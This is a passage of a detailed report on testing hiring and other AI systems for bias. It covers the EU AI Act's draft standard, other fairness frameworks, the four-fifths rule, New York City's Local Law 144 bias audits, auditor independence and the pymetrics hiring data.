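- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under existing product laws, such as those on medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, including those already on the market

An Annex III system that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards or it is intended for public authorities. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, though few software companies could leave a product alone for long. Until December 2027, a vendor that follows the draft and publishes its bias profile is doing more than the Act requires, so this is better evidence of commitment than the same work will be once every vendor must do it.

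The amendment also makes testing easier by widening the permission to use sensitive data. European data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, religion and health, which a company may need to compare groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amended Act extends this to deployers and to other AI systems and models. It creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick notes, but a company will now find it harder to argue that the law prevented it from looking. The safeguards limit onward sharing and require timely deletion, so an outside auditor who arrives later may have the results but not the underlying data.

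### Who writes the standard

The committee that drafts the standards works largely in private. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, states that confidentiality requirements cover all ongoing projects. A complainant to the European Ombudsman objected that the committee does not have to publish its members or the interests they represent, and that its minutes are not public. The Ombudsman noted in that case that the standards bodies face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. On 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open.

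Public comment gives outsiders some influence. The draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, which the committee then had to work through. A successful first vote can reduce that influence. An emergency procedure to speed up AI standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary, lets the bodies skip the final vote after a positive first one and defer comments to the next version. If they use it for prEN 18283, someone who objects now to optional outcome testing may have to wait for a second edition.

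### Texts that nobody has to follow

ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, so it informs readers without setting requirements. According to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), it defines terms and 23 types of bias, and describes ways to assess and treat them. The types range from human habits of thought, such as trusting a machine too readily, to faults in data. The report explains several metrics, including demographic parity and equalised odds, but leaves the choice to the user. Singapore adopted it as a national reference document in 2026.

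A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), covers how to treat unwanted bias and places acceptance criteria at the inception stage, before design begins. Davis and Schmidt find that it avoids the contested question of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. Danish Standards openly makes the same choice in its own specification, which leaves readers to decide which biases are unwanted and gives no guidance on what is fair. A company's claim to follow such a specification therefore does not show which biases it decided to accept.

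IEEE 7003-2024 sets out a process in which developers identify who might be affected, examine whether the data represent them, watch for changes after launch and record their decisions in a bias profile, a term Napolitano also uses for the European draft. The standard does not impose one metric or cut-off for every system.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards agency, is broader still. It groups its advice under the functions govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "measure" is for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but the framework expressly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Following it is voluntary, although some laws reward companies that do. For example, a Texas law passed in 2025 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially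 complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI. The guidance can also change with the government. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

AI Verify combines a written framework with a software toolkit that Singapore's government released as open source in 2023. A developer answers questions about its processes under 11 principles, then runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on its own computers. The developer supplies the model and the data and names the sensitive attributes, and a decision tree helps it choose a fairness metric. The software then produces a report. The Singaporean authorities state that AI Verify does not set ethical standards, and that passing its tests does not guarantee that a system is free of bias. Because the software is open source,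 an outsider with the model and data could repeat the tests, but the developer decides whether to share either.

| Text | Who chooses the groups | Metric | Threshold | Data | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prEN 18283, with the AI Act | Provider, starting from the EU Charter | Provider, with reasons | Provider, before testing | Provider, within the Act's rules on data quality | Authorities | Duty to correct; possible withdrawal or fine |
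| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | User | User | User | User | Whoever the user tells | Nothing |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Developer, after identifying who is affected | Developer | Developer | Developer, with guidance | Whoever the developer tells | No claim to follow the standard if the process is incomplete |
| NIST framework | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Whoever the organisation tells | Nothing directly |
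| AI Verify | Developer | Developer, with a decision tree | Developer | Developer | Whoever the developer tells | Nothing |
| US four-fifths rule | Federal guidelines: sex, race and ethnic group | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Employer's own records | Employer, and agencies on request | Further inquiry; employer may have to justify its procedure |

The four-fifths rule, the oldest of these, is the only one that fixes the groups, the metric and a numerical threshold. New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, fixes the metric and most of the groups, and also requires an independent audit and publication of the results.

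Companies sometimes advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as proof of responsible conduct. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality system the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new one. A certificate can show that a company has an orderly process for setting and reviewing objectives, but not that its hiring tool treats women and men alike.

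California has focused on the auditors. In their 2025 versions, bill AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet rules on independence, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Neither set a bias threshold. *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain* (Belsky, October 2026) describes both bills as central to the state's effort to oversee workplace AI. Its headline presents the auditors as already created, but its summary describes California as "moving to create" the oversight, so the article is not enough evidence to treat either bill as law. A register of auditors would help outsiders find out who carried out an audit and whether the vendor paid them for other work, but it would not settle what the auditors should measure.

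### When software hardens a rule

Software applies the four-fifths rule more rigidly than the law does. The US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations qualify the 0.8 threshold. A ratio above 0.8 may still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, or if special recruitment made the applicant pool unusual.

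These qualifications can reverse the result of a program that checks only whether the ratio is below 0.8. Such a program would flag a small employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.60. But a difference this size arises easily by chance, and selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80. The program would clear a large employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, because the ratio is 0.90, even though chance is not a credible explanation for the difference of 500.

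In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticised computer scientists for this kind of simplification. Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. A case has several stages, which include asking whether the practice is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Researchers gave the name "disparate impact" to a metric based on only one part of the doctrine, the four-fifths rule of thumb. Toolkit developers then built the metric into popular software, where users who don't know the law encounter it as a test of fairness. AI Fairness 360, for instance, has a function with that name, and IBM's online demonstration of the toolkit labels ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair.

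The mistake can help a company mislead people or cause it to misjudge its own test. A vendor that reports "no disparate impact" because its ratio is 0.82 is basing a legal claim on one calculation. An employer may also abandon a job-related test because the software reported a violation that no court would have found.

The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* (2023) examined 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international organisations, and reported that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated a faulty fix. One was the use of the four-fifths rule in automated fairness tests outside the US employment setting it was written for. The others were SHAP and LIME, methods for explaining decisions that researchers have fooled with a harmless stand-in model. Mentioning SHAP does no harm if the tool includes suitable warnings, but a small company is likely to trust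 a method that comes from a government.

Since 2023, the draft European standard has, on Napolitano's account, acknowledged that no system can optimise every metric at once, and it has providers justify their choice instead of applying a US number. The legal basis of the rule has also weakened. A presidential order of April 2025 told US agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. If the EEOC completes its planned withdrawal of the guidelines that 0.8 came from, software may still use the number, because the withdrawal would not change existing code.

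Toolkits could avoid most of these problems by printing the number of people in each group and a confidence interval beside the ratio. They could also label the result simply as a ratio and leave legal conclusions to lawyers.

### A fixed metric or a chosen one

A fixed metric makes products comparable. If every hiring vendor had to report the impact ratio for the same groups, a buyer could rank the products, and a vendor whose ratio was 0.60 could not advertise equal error rates instead. A regulator could enforce the rule without first arguing about definitions. Performative firms have the most to lose, because their easiest option is to choose a flattering measure.

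A metric suited to one use can do harm in another. Suppose a medical tool selects people for a biopsy, and 100 of 1,000 people in one group have the disease but only 20 of 1,000 in another. A perfect tool would refer 100 and 20, for an impact ratio of 0.20. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, it would have to refer at least 60 healthy people from the second group for an unpleasant procedure, or miss sick people in the first. A general law that fixed this metric for all AI systems would force that choice, though no sensible regulator would apply the rule here. Davis and Schmidt see the European bodies as caught between standards too vague to guide anyone and standards too prescriptive for the variety of systems and social values.

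A fixed metric also gives every developer the same target, and Goodhart's law applies most strongly when a whole industry tunes its products to one number. A developer that must defend its own choice of metric at least has to think about the people its system affects. It may not do so honestly, since in practice many engineers copy the metric from an example.

The disagreement is partly about whom to trust. Giving developers discretion works well if they are sincere, or if a competent outsider reads their reasons and can reject them. Under the European draft, that outsider is an authority that has limited time and bears the burden of proof. Discretion is easier to justify for unusual systems than for common ones such as CV screening, where regulators have decades of experience and thousands of employers use similar products. A legislature could fix the metric for common systems and let developers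 choose it for the rest.

Regulators could also require developers to report specific figures without setting the results they must achieve. In the hiring example, four counts for each group are enough to calculate every measure, including the selection rates, both error rates and the precision. The counts are qualified people selected, qualified people rejected, unqualified people selected and unqualified people rejected. These were 48, 12, 4 and 36 for group A, and 24, 6, 7 and 63 for group B. The vendor could still argue that equal opportunity is the right standard for its product, but it could no longer hide the impact ratio of 0.60.

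Employers seldom know whether the people they rejected were qualified, so they could publish selection rates but would have to estimate the error rates. Counts for very small groups might also identify individuals. Somebody must still decide what "qualified" means. If a vendor defines it as resembling the people the employer hired before, all eight numbers can be accurate and still reflect the prejudice in those earlier decisions.

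## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the metric and groups that bias audits must use, rather than letting employers choose them. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is also the longest-running test of whether such audits can check employers' and vendors' claims about fairness.

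### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The text and rules collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) set these conditions for using it:

- An independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary on its website, with the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
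- The employer gives candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tells them which characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants.

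Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers do not use the median score as their cut-off. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, 30 men and 10 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. Using the median gives auditors one figure for employers with different cut-offs, but that figure does not measure the disparity at the cut-off each employer uses.

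Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is therefore 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer that published this result would have complied with the law and could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

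The law penalises failure to conduct the audit, publish its results or give notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but note that the law is unclear about whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

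Because the law sets no pass mark, its effect depends on how job seekers and employers react to the published figures. Job seekers could avoid employers with poor ratios, and employers could press vendors for fairer tools. But applicants have little power to act on the figures. The notice must explain how to request another selection process "if available", but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Someone who dislikes the tool may only be able to apply elsewhere, where a person or another tool may be just as biased.

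### A search of 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, to see what a job seeker could find out. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures cannot establish widespread noncompliance, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives its score 50% of the weight, experience 30% and education 20%, so the law applies. The other gives the score and an interview 40% each and education 20%, so the law does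 not apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

An outsider cannot see these weights. If the students found no audit for an employer, it may not use such a tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, may have decided not to publish its audit, or may have posted it somewhere they did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a published audit shows neither that the employer obeyed the law nor that it broke it. The share of covered employers that published the required audit would be 5% if the law covered all 391, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that published one.

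The same uncertainty applies to larger companies. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so the gap warrants investigation but doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

Employers' discretion can also make the published audits look better than the tools in use. An employer with a poor result has a strong reason to withhold it, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalty. In a hypothetical case, 100 employers each use one hiring tool, and 60 of the tools have no impact ratio below 0.8. If 30% of the employers with these tools publish an audit and only 5% of the others do, 18 of the 20 published audits (90%) will show no low ratio, although only 60%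 of the tools in use have none. Wright and colleagues suggest that discretion may explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8.

One remedy would be to require every large employer to file a short declaration of whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, why. Employers can currently say nothing. They could still lie in a declaration, but the city could then investigate the false statement.

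### What 116 published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent about 18 months looking for those that employers and vendors had published. They searched careers pages, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search engines, and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies.

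They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% that Wright and colleagues reported, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and an audit reports 20 independent ratios, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

A low ratio somewhere in an audit is not strong evidence that a tool is biased. Suppose a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance of a high score, and the auditor compares 14 combinations of sex and race with 100 people in each. Chance alone would push at least one ratio below 0.8 more than 90% of the time, because the rule compares every group with whichever group did best. With 1,000 people in each combination, this would almost never happen. The published figures partly fit this explanation. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women, who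 form the largest groups. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the other 59% showed no clear pattern. The lower rates for non-white groups are worth investigating with larger samples.

Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way, even though the law defines the metric. The city's definition divides each group's rate by that of the best-performing group, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, which means the auditor had used a different group for comparison. One auditor appeared to choose the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The rules allow auditors to leave out the ratios of smaller groups, but the summary must still give those groups' numbers and rates. A buyer comparing two audits may therefore be comparing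 ratios that were calculated differently.

Auditors also used different kinds of data. About 75% of the reports used "historical data", the records of real applicants, while 16% used "test data" and the rest did not make the source clear. The rules permit test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random numbers don't depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

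The rules require the summary to describe how the auditor produced the test data, which makes this kind of fault easier to find, but they don't require anyone to reject the audit.

Audits based on historical data can mislead too. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Readers often could not tell how many of the records came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling different jobs can also hide disparities within each job. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, probably from the same analyses. Sharing an audit is lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably expect JetBlue's audit to describe how the company treats its own applicants.

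The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and so needed no new audit.

Several companies nevertheless advertised the results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes without knowing the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. Such a pass has no basis in the law, and readers learn almost nothing from it if no client ever publishes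 a failure.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83% of the 116 audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves them out of the impact ratio and reports only how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90. Another 20 applicants are of unknown group, and all 20 might belong to this one. If the tool rejected all of them, the group's selection rate is 45 ÷ 120. If it selected all of them, the rate is 65 ÷ 120. In general,

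selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Here the rate lies between 0.375 and 0.542. Dividing by 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.75 and 1.08. The group could therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold, or it could have a higher selection rate than the supposedly most selected group.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely because the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. They kept the worst case as their main illustration partly because the proportional assumption is also doubtful, since people who decline to state their race may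 differ from those who state it.

The range would be much narrower if auditors also published how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which employers usually know. If an audit reported that the tool had selected 9 of the 20 unknown applicants, the group's lowest possible rate would come from adding only the 11 rejected applicants to it, and its highest from adding only the 9 selected ones. The table holds the top group's rate at 0.5 throughout, although some of the unknown applicants could belong to that group and change its rate too.

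| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Lowest impact ratio | Highest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to this group; the tool may have selected any number of them | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Five belong to this group, which makes up a quarter of known applicants; the tool may have selected any number of them | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Any number belong to this group; the tool selected 9 of the 20 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

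The ratio in the third row stays above 0.8, and calculating it does not require guessing how many of the people with missing data belong to the group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate selection rates for people whose group is unknown, which the law does not require, and publish the resulting range beside each impact ratio. This would add little work for employers, since the figure comes from records they already hold.

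Such calculations don't help much for very small groups. If an audit includes three known Native Hawaiian applicants and hundreds of people of unknown race, the group's true ratio could be almost anything.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants seldom know whether an employer used a tool or how much its score counted, which makes it hard for them to complain. According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools when the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work.

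The Comptroller's report of December 2025 covered the first two years of enforcement and judged the system "ineffective". The auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The small number of complaints therefore shows very little about how many employers comply.

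The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers published the results. Nobody had fully investigated these possible violations, and one company may have accounted for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison cannot show how common violations are among employers that had published none.

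The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. Its failure to find the violations therefore suggests weak checking more than an unenforceable law. Independent audits and published results were supposed to let outsiders check employers' claims, and a competent outsider who did so produced useful results.

In its reply, the department said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Those refusals leave the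 gap created by null compliance largely open, because an employer that publishes nothing is unlikely to attract a complaint, and the department has no other routine way of finding it.

If an employer estimates a 1% chance of incurring a full year's maximum penalty, its expected loss from ignoring the law is about $5,500. It would weigh that against the auditor's fee and the risk that a poor ratio leads to a lawsuit. A higher chance of being caught would raise the expected loss, even if the law stayed the same.

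The department has since become generally more assertive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The note advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. Much of the department's recent activity, however, concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service.

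A bill introduced in the city council in 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. The office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement action. The portal would help people who already suspect a violation, but the office would also need to investigate on its own initiative to find employers that have published nothing. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to do this, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

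### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped build, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and may decide whether to rehire them the following year.

Under the rules, an independent auditor can rely on evidence from the vendor whose product it is auditing. In the rules' example, an employer asks its vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor records from several employers. The employer, which bears the legal duty, may never deal with the auditor.

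In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues studied how this worked in practice by interviewing 16 experts and practitioners and analysing the public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose favourable data or comply in form only. In the comments, employers, auditors and civil society groups disagreed about which tools the law should cover and what independence should require. Industry lobbying influenced the definition of a hiring tool and the omission of characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often each problem arises, but the interviewees knew the system from inside, and their worry about favourable data fits the published audits.

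The market for these audits is small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports. Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's review appeared on the blog of DCI, which has an interest in stricter enforcement because it sells the audits. Almost all the employers and vendors with reports for both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor. They may have been satisfied with good work, but a critical auditor also risks losing repeat business.

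Writers on AI audits often cite a field experiment on this conflict of interest from a different industry. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size. One group continued to choose and pay its auditors. For the other, the researchers changed several things:

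- The regulator's side assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent staff repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new arrangement made them about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and this more accurate reporting led the plants to cut their emissions.

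Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment and central payment would have achieved on their own. The repeat measurements probably mattered too, since auditors have more reason to report a reading correctly when they know someone may check it. A city that copied only the central fund would probably see a smaller improvement.

The comparison between pollution audits and hiring software audits is also imperfect. Pollution has a physical measurement and a legal limit, so an auditor in Gujarat could please a client by reporting a false number. New York sets no such limit, and an auditor there can produce a favourable result without falsifying anything, by pooling helpful records or using test data. Random assignment of auditors would reduce the motive for this, but the city would also need to specify which records they must use. Otherwise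 an honest auditor could still receive a selective dataset from the vendor.

New York could adopt the main features without waiting for new statistical methods. Employers or vendors would pay a fee into a fund, and the department would assign a qualified auditor from a list. The department would then recalculate a random sample of audits from the original records. With only 11 known auditors, assignment could cause delays, and some auditors might not understand the tool they were assigned. Vendors would also worry about giving confidential records to an auditor they had not chosen. The recalculation would be the easiest part to introduce first, because an impact ratio takes seconds to compute once the records are available. The Comptroller's staff also found possible violations without overhauling the audit system.

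## Outcome data from deployed systems

A study published in 2026 used the hiring vendor pymetrics's own records to recalculate its impact ratios separately for each job. Pymetrics had done more than most of its competitors to demonstrate that its products were fair. It had released a free bias testing tool, built its models to meet the four-fifths rule and paid university researchers to audit them. With its records, researchers can compare the results of those tests with what happened to applicants.

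### How pymetrics tested its models

pymetrics screened applicants with short computer games based on psychological experiments, which it used to measure traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, it trained a model to recognise applicants who played the games like the employer's own successful staff, usually 50 to 100 people.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics tested each model for bias. Its data scientists ran the model on a reference sample, typically of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex. The lowest group pass rate had to be at least four-fifths of the highest at two different cut-offs. The company said it would release only models that were both accurate enough and fair enough.

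Pymetrics first wrote its testing software for internal use, according to VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open-sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool*. It released the public version, audit-AI, in May 2018. The tool compares groups' pass rates and checks whether the differences are statistically significant, but leaves users to remove any bias. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car and promised "frequent checks" on fairness among real applicants once a model was in use.

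Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which draws on a sample of 18 vendors, found that the industry rarely gives details of its methods or of how it tries to avoid bias.

### A paid audit with a narrow question

A team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. The company paid through a research grant to the university, in full and before it received the findings, so payment could not depend on the result. The team kept the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

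Wilson and colleagues reported five main findings:

- The software calculated the four-fifths rule correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- The models did not use race or sex as inputs.
- The auditors could not get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data about an employer's staff.
- Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist made this unlikely.
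- Some groups had more missing game data than others. pymetrics filled the gaps with median values, and using other methods made little difference to the impact ratios.

They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limitations. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the case as a good example of accountable AI.

The audit had substantial limitations. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games measured the intended traits, or whether those traits were related to job performance. They saw the code for seven completed projects but received the full data for only one.

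Wilson and colleagues did not audit pymetrics' checks on models already in use. They recognised that the reference sample might not resemble the people who applied for a particular job, but considered these checks a reasonable safeguard because pymetrics said it withdrew and replaced any model that failed them. The audit was therefore good evidence that pymetrics ran its release test as described, but not that real applicants got the results the test predicted.

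### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers counted an application as rejected if the model did not recommend the applicant. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand.

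Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives an impact ratio of 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants. The researchers also averaged the ratios from individual positions, which gave 0.870 and 0.839 respectively. All four ratios are above 0.8, in line with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers.

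Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
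| People in the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages in the third row include people whom the models recommended, so they do not mean that bias kept a quarter of Black applicants from getting a job. They are higher than the percentages of positions because the affected positions attracted more applications from these groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

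Testing hundreds of positions will produce some low ratios by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant findings on average. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82. Chance also cannot easily explain why only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

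The researchers examined combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 audit had left out, and found that 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. When they looked at sex alone, they found adverse impact against women in only 17 positions, which received less than 1% of women's applications.

About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as members of any of the four racial groups, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are likely too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

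### How pooling hides a disparity

Combining several jobs can make a large disparity disappear. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 100 of 200 = 50% | 160 of 200 = 80% | 0.625 |
| Second job | 160 of 200 = 80% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 0.625 |
| Both jobs together | 260 of 400 = 65% | 260 of 400 = 65% | 1.00 |

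Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures are equal. A person in group A who wants the first job does not benefit from group A's advantage in the second. US guidelines therefore call for assessing adverse impact job by job.

Even a test designed for data from several sources can miss this pattern. According to its description, pymetrics' *audit-AI* offers the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test for comparing groups across regions or over time. The standard version takes the difference between the number of people selected from a group and the number expected under equal treatment, and adds up these differences over all the separate tables. For the two jobs above, it would find 30 too few selections from group A in the first and 30 too many in the second, which add up to zero. The test is good at detecting a disparity that runs in the same direction everywhere,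 but someone looking for opposite disparities has to examine each job separately.

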